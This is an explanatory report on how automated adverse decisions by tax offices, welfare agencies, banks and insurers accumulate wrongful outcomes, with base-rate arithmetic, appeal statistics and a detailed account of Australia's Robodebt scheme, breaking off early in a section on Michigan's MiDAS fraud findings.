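# How many small automated decisions add up to large harm: evidence from benefits, banking, insurance, credit and online platforms

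## Why small wrongful decisions add up, and why case-by-case review misses them

Tax offices, benefit agencies, banks, insurers and online platforms use software to make, or help make, millions of decisions a year about individual people. Many of these are *adverse decisions*, which take something from a person or refuse them something, such as a debt notice, a suspended payment, a locked account or a denied claim. An adverse decision is *wrongful* if the person should not have received it, given the full facts and the law. The usual safeguard is the right to ask for a review of one's own case. This works tolerably well for unrelated errors. But when one faulty rule produces thousands of wrongful decisions, each recipient argues a separate case, and the rule can stay in use for months before anyone with the power to stop it notices the fault.

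### A held tax refund

An American who files a tax return and expects a refund may instead receive a letter from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, saying that someone has filed a return under their Social Security number and that they need to verify both their identity and the return. According to the IRS's *Understanding your 5071C notice*, the recipient should have ready the return, the previous year's return if there was one, and the supporting papers for both. The IRS's *Don't file Form 14039, Identity Theft Affidavit, if you received letter 5747C* states that if the recipient of that related letter does not respond, the agency will not process the return or pay the refund. After a successful check, the refund can still take up to nine more weeks. People can telephone, but in the 2026 filing season IRS staff answered only 19% of the 2.4 million calls to the line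 for these cases, according to the IRS's *Highlights a largely successful filing season and priorities for 2027* (2026). The average refund that season was $3,275.

The IRS sent 3.7 million of these verification notices in 2024, or about 71,000 a week, according to *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity* (2026), an audit by the Treasury inspector general who oversees the agency. Identity-theft filters, 76 of them by the 2025 season, select the returns that need verification. They selected 4.4 million returns in 2024, and 2.4 million of those were legitimate. Those 2.4 million were only 1.4% of all returns filed. The IRS had confirmed identity theft in 185,000 cases by late December. The other roughly 1.8 million returns had no finding either way, and they could easily include legitimate filers who never answered the letter.

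A *flag* is a system's mark that a case looks suspicious, made before anyone acts on it. At the IRS, a flag generally leads to a *freeze*, which is a block on money or an account that lasts until someone lifts it. Freezes are hard to contest because the institution can always reply that it has not decided yet. According to *Letter 5216C, Taxpayer Cannot Authenticate*, from the Taxpayer Advocate Service (an independent office inside the IRS that helps taxpayers in difficulty), a taxpayer's formal remedy is to sue in federal court if the IRS has not processed the return within six months of filing, but few people will sue the federal government over $3,275.

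### Fixed rules, data matching and learned models

People tend to call all of this software "the algorithm", which hides differences that matter once something goes wrong.

A fixed rule is a condition that a person has written down, such as holding any refund above a certain sum if the return has certain features. The IRS filters, as TIGTA describes them, look largely like this, with criteria and dollar thresholds that staff adjust. A bad rule makes the same mistake every time, and anyone with access can read the rule and see why.

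*Data matching* means comparing two sets of records about the same people and treating a mismatch as a sign of error or fraud. Australia's Robodebt scheme and Britain's child benefit suspensions based on travel data both began this way. The comparison may run correctly and still mislead, because a record is wrong or because the two records don't measure the same thing. A single wrong record can have serious consequences. Kiplinger's *What Happens When Social Security Thinks You're Dead?* reports that the Social Security Administration mistakenly declares up to 12,000 living Americans dead each year. Their benefits stop. A wrong entry in a credit file can reach many lenders at once.

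A learned model is a formula a computer has fitted to past cases, such as card payments that later proved fraudulent or honest. It produces a score, and someone chooses the score above which the system acts. Nobody wrote the rule, so people can't simply read it. The model performs well only while new cases resemble the old ones.

Staff may still sign off decisions from any of these systems. The usefulness of this check depends on how long they spend on each decision and what information they can see.

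### Counting wrongful decisions before a stop

Call the number of adverse decisions a system issues per week its *decision rate*, and the fraction of them that are wrongful its *wrongful share*. If both hold steady, then

wrongful decisions issued before a stop = decision rate × weeks until the stop × wrongful share

If a system issues 5,000 decisions a week, 10% of them wrongful, and runs for 8 weeks before someone halts it, it produces 5,000 × 8 × 0.10 = 4,000 wrongful decisions. One caseworker who issues 25 decisions a week with the same error rate would produce 20 in that time. Two hundred such caseworkers would also produce 4,000, so speed is not the only difference. A fault in a shared rule repeats the same mistake about the same sort of person, which two hundred caseworkers seldom do unless they all follow one bad manual.

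*Detection delay*, the time between the first wrongful decisions and when someone able to stop the system recognises the fault, usually accounts for most of the weeks until the stop. Halving any of the three factors halves the total, but they are not equally easy to control. Nobody knows the wrongful share of a new fault in advance, and the detection delay depends on who complains and who listens. But an institution chooses its decision rate, and can set a ceiling on it, called a *rate limit*, before it knows anything about the fault. In the example, a rate limit of 500 decisions a week would have kept wrongful decisions to 400. It would also have slowed correct decisions by the same factor, from 36,000 to 3,600 over the eight weeks.

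The rate and the share can both change at once. TIGTA describes how the IRS changed its filters for 2024 after noticing more fraud on returns with a certain feature, which the public version of the audit conceals. Selections of these returns rose from 78,000 to 263,000, and the legitimate share rose from 22% to 50%. The number of legitimate returns selected therefore rose from roughly 17,000 to over 130,000, nearly eightfold, while total selections of these returns grew a little over threefold. The IRS did get some benefit, since the number of selected returns that it had not found legitimate about doubled.

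The formula counts decisions, which captures only part of the harm. A freeze continues to cause harm until someone lifts it, even after the system stops issuing new ones. *Redress*, which means restoring money or standing and compensating for the consequences, may take much longer than switching off the system.

### Rare offences and false alarms

The share of wrongful decisions may be higher than 10%. Suppose a bank screens 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, with a detector that catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

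| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags, about 8%, are correct. Yet the detector classifies 99% of accounts correctly, so its makers could advertise it as 99% accurate without lying. (A detector that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.)

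Before any flag, the odds that an account is fraudulent are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-flag rate, or 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. The odds that a flagged account is fraudulent are therefore 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. For half the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the bank would have to cut false flags from 1% of honest accounts to about 0.09%.

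*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, taking its likelihood ratio for violent reoffending as 4.3. If 17.3% of defendants reoffend violently, 47% of the people it flags do so. With no change in the tool, that share falls to 18% if 5% of defendants reoffend violently, and to 8% if 2% do. Stefan Axelsson made the same argument about computer intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that cybersecurity researchers still lack a clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate needs to be. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) faults the EU's Court of Justice for not dealing with the base-rate problem when it ruled on the mass screening of air passengers' records.

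Real figures from banks are similar to the invented ones. In *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017), a study of card payments at the bank BBVA, about 12% of flags were correct at a detection rate of 89%. A better model raised the share of correct flags to 41%. This cut wrong flags from more than seven per fraud caught to about one and a half, but most flags were still wrong. In an undated paper, the payments network Swift puts the share of money-laundering alerts that are false at roughly 70% to 95%, but warns that the data are hard to collate.

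Trials before launch do not always reveal the problem. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions justified an algorithm for housing benefit with a pilot in which two out of three "high risk" cases were receiving the wrong amount, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). But over three years of real use, The Guardian reported, two-thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate, so officials had investigated more than 200,000 people unnecessarily. Perhaps the pilot drew on claims that contained more errors to begin with, which would be enough to produce such a drop in accuracy.

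A wrong flag need not do more harm than the intrusive review those 200,000 people went through. The harm depends on what happens between the flag and the decision. If staff check the 10,890 flagged accounts properly before acting, the 9,990 honest customers may never hear of it. If the bank freezes flagged accounts automatically, all those customers lose access to their money, and 92% of the freezes are wrongful.

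Institutions have little incentive to pay for the checking. The BBVA study estimates the cost of a wrongly blocked payment by assuming that half of such payments never go through on the card, and that the bank then loses its 1.75% fee. A wrongly blocked €100 purchase therefore costs the bank less than €1 on average, while a missed €100 fraud counts as a €100 loss. The calculation leaves out the harm to the customer, such as embarrassment at the till. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. In the model, detection costs a firm money, but harsh penalties cost it nothing if others bear the harm of false accusations, so the firm chooses severe penalties and little detection. A planner who counted that harm would audit more and penalise less.

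### What appeals can and cannot reveal

Institutions defending their systems often point to how few people complain or how few win. The *reversal rate* is the fraction of challenged decisions that are overturned, and it can differ greatly from the wrongful share.

Let a be the fraction of decisions that people appeal and r the fraction of appeals that succeed, and assume for now that appeals always reach the right answer. Then the decisions overturned on appeal, a × r of the total, were wrongful, and those upheld, a × (1 − r), were right. The rest were never appealed, so any number of them could be wrongful. The wrongful share of all decisions can therefore lie anywhere from a × r, if every unappealed decision was right, to 1 − a × (1 − r), if every one was wrong.

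If people appeal a = 0.2% of 10,000 decisions and r = 80% of appeals succeed, twenty people appeal, sixteen win and four lose. The number of wrongful decisions is then between 16 and 9,996, or 0.16% to 99.96%. If those who appeal are at least as likely to have been wronged as those who don't, the wrongful share cannot exceed the reversal rate, so the upper bound falls to 80% while the lower bound stays at 0.16%. This assumption seems plausible, though people may also appeal because they have time, money or a lawyer.

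American health insurance offers two real cases. Insurers selling plans on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, and patients appealed about 0.3% of them. Insurers upheld 66% of the denials on appeal, according to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. The share of all denials that were wrongful could therefore be anywhere from about 0.1% to 99.8%. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public programme for older Americans, insurers refused 4.1 million requests for advance approval of treatment in the same year. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* gives an appeal rate of 11.5%, with 80.7% of appeals at least partly successful. Counting partial successes as wrongful decisions,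 the range is about 9% to 98%. The reversal rates are 34% and 81%, but these numbers alone cannot establish which group of insurers was wrong more often. Both ranges also depend heavily on the assumption that appeals reach the right answer, even though the insurers were reviewing their own denials.

If the same appeal figures apply to the system that makes 5,000 decisions a week, then after eight weeks it has issued 40,000 decisions, 4,000 of them wrongful. Eighty people have appealed, and 64 of them have won or will win. If twenty reviewers share the files, each sees about three successful appeals among their other cases. Each reviewer properly corrects and closes those files, but the job doesn't require them to check whether the errors had the same cause or to look for the other 3,936 people who received wrongful decisions.

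*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) suggests finding the share of wrongful decisions by reviewing a set of past cases more intensively to establish which decisions were right. The cases have to come from all decisions, including those nobody challenged.

### Why people do not challenge

Part of the explanation is that contesting a small decision can cost more than a person can expect to recover. Someone with an 80% chance of recovering $60 should, on money alone, give up once the effort costs more than $48, and an afternoon on hold plus a trip to copy documents will cost more than that. If all 4,000 people in the example make this sensible choice, the institution keeps $240,000 that isn't its own.

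Many people never weigh whether to contest a decision, because they don't know what they would be contesting. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) says that claimants often cannot tell why an agency refused them, what evidence would help, or how the appeals process works. It adds that leaving people to work this out for themselves is part of how government operates at scale. KFF found that "other" was the largest category of reasons HealthCare.gov insurers reported for in-network denials, at 36%. In a 2023 KFF survey, 51% of consumers were unsure whether they had a right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and another 9% thought they had none. Congress passed a law in 2025 to make the notices the IRS sends when it changes a return for a "math error" clearer. The Taxpayer Advocate had asked for these notices to give the specific reason for the change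 and to mention that the taxpayer has 60 days to object.

Deadlines keep some wrongful decisions from being reviewed. In November 2025 a federal court held that the pandemic had suspended certain tax deadlines until July 2023, which means tens of millions of people may have paid penalties and interest they did not owe. While the government appealed, most had to file a claim by July 10, 2026 to keep their right to a refund. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026) expected that the vast majority would not know this and would lose the money, while those with professional advisers would file in time.

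The class action, one lawsuit on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, was meant for losses too small to sue over individually. Its best-known defence is Judge Posner's 2004 opinion in *Carnegie v. Household International, Inc*, a case about loans against tax refunds. A bank made the loans, often at annual interest above 100%, to people who could not wait a few weeks for the IRS to pay. The 17 million borrowers alleged that the bank and a tax preparer had concealed their dealings with each other. A rejected settlement had valued their claims at $15 to $30 each, or $255 million to $510 million altogether. Posner wrote that the realistic alternative to a class action was "zero individual suits, as only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". Klerman, in the University of Chicago Law Review, draws out the economic reasoning that without class actions nobody would bring such cases, and nothing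 would deter wrongs that are small for each victim but large in total.

Class actions may still deter wrongdoing, since the defendant pays either way, but they compensate class members poorly. In the refund-loan case, the courts rejected a settlement that offered a $25 million fund, about $1.50 per borrower, and the appeals court had worried that the class's own lawyers were colluding with the defendants. Johnston (2017), in *High Cost Little Compensation No Harm to Deter*, examined class actions in the federal court for northern Illinois and argues that lawyers' fees often exceed everything the class receives, and that in the largest cases only a small fraction of the class gets any money.

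### The case for automation

Some fraud is committed by customers. A *chargeback* is the reversal of a card payment after the cardholder disputes it, and the merchant usually bears the loss. A bank that accepts every dispute therefore makes honest merchants pay for false claims. PYMNTS's *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026) describes a survey in which false claims made up 4.5% of fraud dollars, about double the share a year earlier.

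The IRS filters stopped $7 billion in fraudulent refunds between the start of 2024 and November 2025, and they may also have saved taxpayers more waiting than they caused. TIGTA reports that a taxpayer whose identity a thief has successfully used waits about 18 months for the IRS to resolve the case, whereas the IRS posted held returns within 13 days on average once the filer had verified their identity. Sparing 185,000 people an 18-month wait saves roughly 14 million weeks, or six weeks for each of the 2.4 million legitimate returns that the filters selected in 2024. If the average honest filer lost less time than that, the filters reduced waiting overall. This calculation assumes that every confirmed theft would have become an 18-month case, which probably overstates the time saved. TIGTA also did not measure how long people take to get through verification, so the filters could have either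 reduced or increased total waiting.

Removing the software would not eliminate error either, because human adjudicators overlook evidence and treat like cases differently. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes training systems on past decisions to catch both problems. Automation also allows correction in bulk. From 2023 to 2025, the IRS released almost 634,000 selected returns after a weekly analysis found a low probability of identity theft, without asking the taxpayers for anything. Once staff know that a fixed rule is faulty, they can list every case it affected and reverse the decisions together, including those of people who never complained. They can't do this when two hundred caseworkers have each made their own errors of judgement, because no shared rule identifies the affected cases.

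Learned models make it harder to identify everyone who is owed repayment. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) tested three automated systems on complaints that differed only in writing style. The average gaps between styles in how often the systems awarded money were under half a percentage point, so a check of group averages would have found little wrong. But two versions of the same complaint received different monetary decisions between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. A search for everyone with the same facts would therefore return both people who were awarded money and people who were not, and staff would have to decide those cases again to know whom to repay.

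## Australia's Robodebt scheme: welfare debts calculated from averaged income

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services demanded money from more than 400,000 current and former welfare recipients. The scheme had several official names but became known as Robodebt, a name the media gave it. The department matched its own records against the tax office's, then applied a fixed rule rather than a learned model. The rule assumed that people earned the same amount every fortnight, although the law based benefits on what they actually earned in each one. The government has since cancelled the debts and refunded the payments.

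The fullest account comes from a royal commission, an inquiry that can compel documents and testimony. The commission, led by former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. According to its overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officials knew before the scheme began that it had a legal problem.

### How averaging produced a debt

Employers tell the Australian tax office how much they paid each worker over a financial year. The department's computers compared that total with the income the person had declared while on benefit. If the two differed, the department sent a letter asking the person to go online and explain. If the person entered their pay for each fortnight, usually from old payslips, the system used those amounts. If they did not reply, left gaps or confirmed the tax office's total, the system divided the total evenly among the fortnights of the job.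 It then calculated the benefit due on that income and treated anything paid above that amount as a debt, often adding a 10% penalty. The department deducted repayments from current benefits. If people had left the benefit system, it referred their debts to collectors and could take their tax refunds.

Here is a simplified example, with invented benefit rules. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit with no pay. She correctly declares no income while on benefit. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which averages out at A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100, then

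false debt = 13 fortnights × 0.50 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$5,850

She owes nothing. With the penalty, the department would ask her for A$6,435.

Everyone in this example could have reported accurately. The Commission notes that employers did not need to give dates more precise than the financial year, so a six-month job could look as if it had lasted twelve months.

Richard Glenn was the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. His 2017 report on the department's benefits programme, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, describes a real case much like the invented one. A woman he calls Ms H left a job in November 2010, moved away and claimed unemployment benefit, but the tax office's data showed her in that job for the entire year. The system raised a debt of A$5,874.53 against her, which was later reduced to zero.

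Averaging can also make a debt too small. Suppose someone is on benefit all year under the same rules and earns A$400 in 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. Their benefit should fall by A$150 in each fortnight with earnings, or A$1,950 in total. Averaging gives an income of A$200 in all 26 fortnights and a reduction of A$50 in each, or A$1,300, so the department would miss A$650. The big false debts arise when averaging moves wages from a period of work into a period on benefit. They therefore affect people who worked for part of the year and claimed for the rest, as unemployment benefit is meant to allow. Students have the same problem because the Australian tax year and academic year don't coincide, as Peter Whiteford points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

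The department knew of these problems before it began using averaging by default. In 2014, its own analysis found that averaged debts differed from manual calculations in just over 95% of cases, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure includes differences of any size in either direction, so it does not measure the share of debts that were wrongly raised.

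### From 20,000 investigations a year to 20,000 letters a week

The data matching predated Robodebt. By Glenn's account, it turned up roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 that looked most likely to involve an overpayment. A compliance officer asked the person for payslips and, if that failed, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Under departmental guidelines, officers could average a person's income only after they had tried every other way of finding the real figure.

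From September 2016 the department sent about 20,000 letters a week. It expected to carry out 783,000 reviews in the 2016–17 financial year. Staff costs had previously kept investigations to about 385 a week, an unplanned limit that the new system removed.

Most of the saving came from skipping the investigation rather than doing it faster. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, by Meers, Durvasula and two colleagues on the Ombudsman's staff, explains that the scale of the system depended on the decision to accept averaged tax data, because officers no longer had to obtain fortnightly pay records. Recipients had to find those records instead.

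Recipients were much worse placed than the department to obtain proof of their past income. The letters asked about income from up to six financial years earlier, but the department's own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, changed hands or lost their records, and recipients could not compel a company to open its payroll files. The department had that power but stopped using it.

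The Commission found that staff deliberately left the compliance section's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Many letters went to old addresses. The letters also asked people to confirm their income without warning them what would happen if they did. A casual security guard, called Mr S in Glenn's report, confirmed an annual total because it was correct. The system averaged it and billed him for A$3,777.43, which was reduced to zero after he disputed it. Ms D had payslips and a diary of her hours but couldn't work out how to enter them. She asked for a reassessment online and, by her account, received a text message at two the next morning upholding the debt of A$2,203.24. An officer later looked at the payslips and cut the debt to A$332.21.

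Glenn gives before-and-after figures for five people. Their debts totalled A$16,211 at first and A$1,210 after reassessment, a fall of 93%. All five had complained to the Ombudsman, so the average error across all debts may have been much smaller.

In a 2015 trial, before the online system was running, about 60% of recipients did not respond to the department at all, let alone complain. Once the system was running, the department averaged the income of people who did not respond. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the system.

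The share of wrongful debts probably also rose because the department moved on to less suspicious discrepancies. Officers had already reviewed the 20,000 most suspicious cases for each year, and the Commission thought these had probably yielded most of the money that people really owed. The remaining cases were more likely to have innocent explanations, and the department now examined them less carefully.

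People were involved in the scheme, so their absence does not explain all of the harm. In the year before the online system opened, staff applied the same approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. In early 2017 the minister responsible for the department added a manual step before the system could calculate an averaged debt, and in 2018 the department brought in workers from labour-hire companies because so many recipients needed to talk to someone. None of these people had the job of asking whether averaging was lawful. Debt collection remained largely automatic. The department could order banks and the tax office to hand over a debtor's money, and the computer issued the vast majority of those orders, according to passages from the Commission's report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

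### How the fault survived scrutiny

Slow detection explains little of why Robodebt lasted so long, because lawyers raised the problem before the first letter went out. In late 2014, the Department of Social Services, which made welfare policy while Human Services ran the payments, was advised by its own lawyers that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A brief to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way overpayments were calculated would not change. The Commission attributes this to a drive for savings. The government expected the whole package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching.

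Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in the department, warned her supervisors in early 2016 that the process missed information needed to calculate a debt properly. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, who, according to the Commission, failed to engage with her concerns.

By December 2016 the press had reported many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of them from a debt collector. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister that month and identified averaging as a cause. The Ombudsman received only 241 complaints about the system's debts between November 2016 and January 2017, although the department had sent debt notices under it to 126,571 people in 2016. That is about one complaint for every 500 people sent a notice, though the periods don't quite match and many more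 people complained to the department itself.

Those complaints prompted an inquiry, which Glenn opened in January 2017 and finished in April. It was the best early chance of stopping the scheme. He criticised the letters, the website, the penalty and the lack of help for vulnerable people, and the department accepted his recommendations. But he also concluded that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available" to the department when it made the decision. Almost any calculation would meet that standard, including one that used annual income to estimate what a person earned each fortnight.

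Glenn also rejected press claims of a 20% error rate. About 20% of people who received a letter had no debt, a similar share to that under the old manual process, and he thought it reasonable to ask people to explain a discrepancy. He was right that sending a letter to ask for an explanation is not an error. But the other 80% of cases were not necessarily correct, because people who never replied were given debts calculated from averaged income and therefore counted among the 80%.

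He rightly asked the department how many debts were likely to be too high, and it replied that it had done no modelling. His report recommended testing a sizeable sample of debts, including those of people who had never responded.

Officials at Social Services also withheld the 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman at first, and later supplied it with a false explanation of how the department had dealt with the problem, according to the Attorney-General's Department. They also sent him new advice, written that January, which supported averaging as a last resort without citing any law. The Commission found that the conduct of three officials was designed to mislead him, and did. Ministers then used his report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. An inquiry that misses a fault can be worse than no inquiry, because critics then have to overcome its conclusion as well as the original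 decision.

On 8 March 2017, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could challenge a debt after an internal review, held that averaging could not support a debt without other evidence. Pro Bono Australia cites a count by The Guardian of 76 further cases in which members set debts aside for the same reason, and the government appealed none of them. An appeal would have produced a published ruling, but first-level decisions remained unpublished, so a person with an identical debt had no way of learning that someone else had won.

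The department complied with each tribunal ruling in the case concerned but continued to average other recipients' income. Although it had a legal duty to take account of relevant tribunal decisions when applying policy, its officials treated each decision as a problem with the evidence in a single file and sent staff to find better evidence for that file.

In 2018, outside solicitors gave draft advice that the law did not permit averaging, but officials never had the advice finalised. In early 2019, a recipient named Masterton sued in the Federal Court. Government lawyers told the department in March that averaging could not establish her debt. The department could either defend the method and get a ruling, or recalculate her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case. It chose to recalculate, which cleared Masterton's debt but avoided a judgment in her case that would have helped hundreds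 of thousands of people.

The department asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion. In September 2019 he advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady wage over the same period. A second recipient, Amato, had also sued, and the government settled her case with a court declaration to the same effect. On 19 November 2019 the responsible minister announced that the department would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income.

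The Commission considers that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017. By then it had been running for about a year and a half, and it continued for almost three more years, although the department suspended averaging for some unfinished reviews between February and August 2017. About two-thirds of the scheme's life came after its fault was public knowledge. Better detection alone would have made little difference in those years. Someone outside the two departments needed both the power to stop the debts and a reason to do so.

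### Reconciling the numbers

Published counts of Robodebt's victims differ because sources counted different things. The most useful totals are in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Justice Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation.

| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 866,857 | Possible overpayments from 2010–13 that the government first planned to review | The Commission |
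| 126,571 | People sent debt notices under the online system in 2016 | Glenn |
| About 433,000 | People against whom the government asserted averaged debts over the whole scheme | Beach |
| About 381,000 | Those among the 433,000 from whom it recovered money | Beach |

Other sources give rounder totals. The news agency AAP, in The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, reports about 450,000 people affected, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. The higher figures may include people who received a letter but never had an averaged debt, though neither source defines the group it counts.

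The two sources agree more closely on the amounts of money. Beach puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, of which the government collected about A$751 million. The Commission's figures, from three years earlier, were A$1.751 billion and A$746 million. On Beach's numbers, the average debt was about A$4,070, and those who paid had paid an average of about A$1,970.

Nobody reliably knows how many of the 433,000 people owed nothing at all. Some had been overpaid, though not by the amount on the notice. The government eventually cancelled every debt based on averaged income without trying to work out who had been overpaid.

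### Refunds, then two settlements

Refunds were the simplest part of the redress because the department knew which debts had come from averaging and could reverse them in bulk. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose a central claim in a class action over the scheme, and the government announced that it would repay what it had collected on those debts and reduce the unpaid ones to zero. Recipients did not have to prove that averaging had made their own debt wrong.

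Compensation for the consequences has been slower. The government settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, and the court approved a payment of about A$112 million in June 2021. Shared among 381,000 people, that would be less than A$300 each. The Commission then published thousands of documents that the recipients' lawyers had not seen, including evidence of what officials had known. In September 2024, two recipients applied to appeal against the settlement's approval so they could claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly acted outside the law. The government agreed to pay more.

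On 23 June 2026 Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and A$60 million for administration. People who repaid an averaged debt can generally receive A$1,750 without proving loss. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as the government had collected, can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which can lead to a much larger payment, including up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. Recipients get nothing from the settlement if they were sent a letter and the department then calculated their debt from income details they had supplied.

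This time people had to register by 6 March 2026 or lose the right to claim, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). About 116,000 people met the deadline, and AAP puts the final number at about 125,000 after a period for late registrations. That is 29% of the 433,000. Beach gives a registration rate of 34.4%, which implies a smaller base of perhaps 340,000 to 360,000 people.

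The first settlement had not required people to register. One objector told the court that many of those affected were vulnerable and would not realise they now had to. Beach thought it plausible that a significant part of the group struggled with any kind of bureaucracy, and he declined to treat the registration rate as a sign of either satisfaction or discontent. He still found the requirement proper because the new settlement was complex. That reasoning has some force for individual claims for lost earnings or illness, which do need a claimant. It is harder to see why people due a fixed A$1,750, with no proof required, had to register for it.

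A payment of A$1,750 probably depended on many people not registering. Paying that amount to all 381,000 people who had repaid something would have cost about A$667 million, well over the whole fund, although some of them would have qualified only for the smaller amount. Any compensation left at the end goes back to the government.

Services Australia, which succeeded the department, gives the latest timetable on its page *New robodebt class action settlement*. Fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments are due to start in mid-2028. Someone who received a false debt in late 2016 and chose individual assessment will have waited more than eleven years for payment.

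AAP puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which is about the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements. But the government was never entitled to the money it claimed as debts. The settlements alone cost it about A$660 million, not counting the cost of running the scheme.

### What has changed since the Commission

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, two of which deal directly with automated decisions. In one, it asked the government to consider a single legal framework for automation in public services, which would give people a clear route to review, require agencies to explain their systems in plain language, and let independent experts inspect the rules. In the other, it proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit such systems. If the government had published the averaging rule in 2016, any welfare lawyer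 could have worked through an example like the one above.

iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government had accepted the recommendation to consider a framework, which did not commit it to creating one. An opinion piece in The New Daily complained in April 2026 that the government had set up neither the framework nor the auditing body. It also described newer automated assessments in which a reviewer, even at the tribunal, can only order that the system be run again. Running it again will repeat any error caused by its rules.

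Tribunal reform has gone further. A new Administrative Review Tribunal has replaced the old one, with a panel that can take up decisions raising issues of wider significance. Hall & Wilcox's *Automated decision-making* describes this change as a partial answer to the Commission. The Commission had also called for important first-level welfare rulings to be published and for a system to bring them to senior officials' attention. These measures address the failure of 2017, when tribunal members repeatedly reached the same conclusion and officials treated each ruling as applying to only one recipient.

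In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Terry Carney argues that such changes better protect individual rights and show some promise, still untested, against system-wide harm, but do little about the more powerful structural causes of that harm. He calls for a broader set of measures. Carney had ruled against the department as a tribunal member, and an article he later published in 2018 helped prompt the solicitors' advice. Robodebt supports his argument about structural causes. Its officials already had legal advice, staff warnings and tribunal rulings, but were under pressure to deliver savings that depended on ignoring them. A check before launch could have prevented the debts, which a better appeal route can address only after people have received them.

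A later case suggests that software may not be updated when the law changes. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers who repeatedly miss their obligations, a computer system automatically cancelled 964 people's payments between 2022 and 2024, and each person lost the income they were living on. Parliament had changed the law in 2022 to require officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling, but the system kept cancelling payments automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful. They averaged fewer than ten a week, far fewer than Robodebt's decisions. The low rate limited the number of people affected, but the fault still wasn't stopped quickly.

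## Michigan's automated unemployment fraud findings, 2013 to 2015

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency issued more than 60,000 findings of benefit fraud, and in most cases no employee made the decision. Its new software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), sometimes averaged people's income much as Robodebt did. But while Australians who ignored Robodebt letters received a debt, often with a 10% penalty, the Michigan agency recorded people who didn't respond as having committed fraud, with a penalty of up to 400%.

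### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

The fullest description of MiDAS is in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five people accused of fraud. Judge David Lawson wrote that the system, "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", applied "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency had supplied to its software contractor.

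MiDAS compared claimants' statements with employers' reports and sent a questionnaire when the two disagreed. Claimants had 10 days to reply if they had chosen electronic correspondence, or 14 days on paper. If they missed the deadline, the rules required a finding that they had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers produced the same finding, even if the claimant had indicated that they did not mean to give false information. The software had no means of assessing intent, which distinguishes fraud from a mistake.

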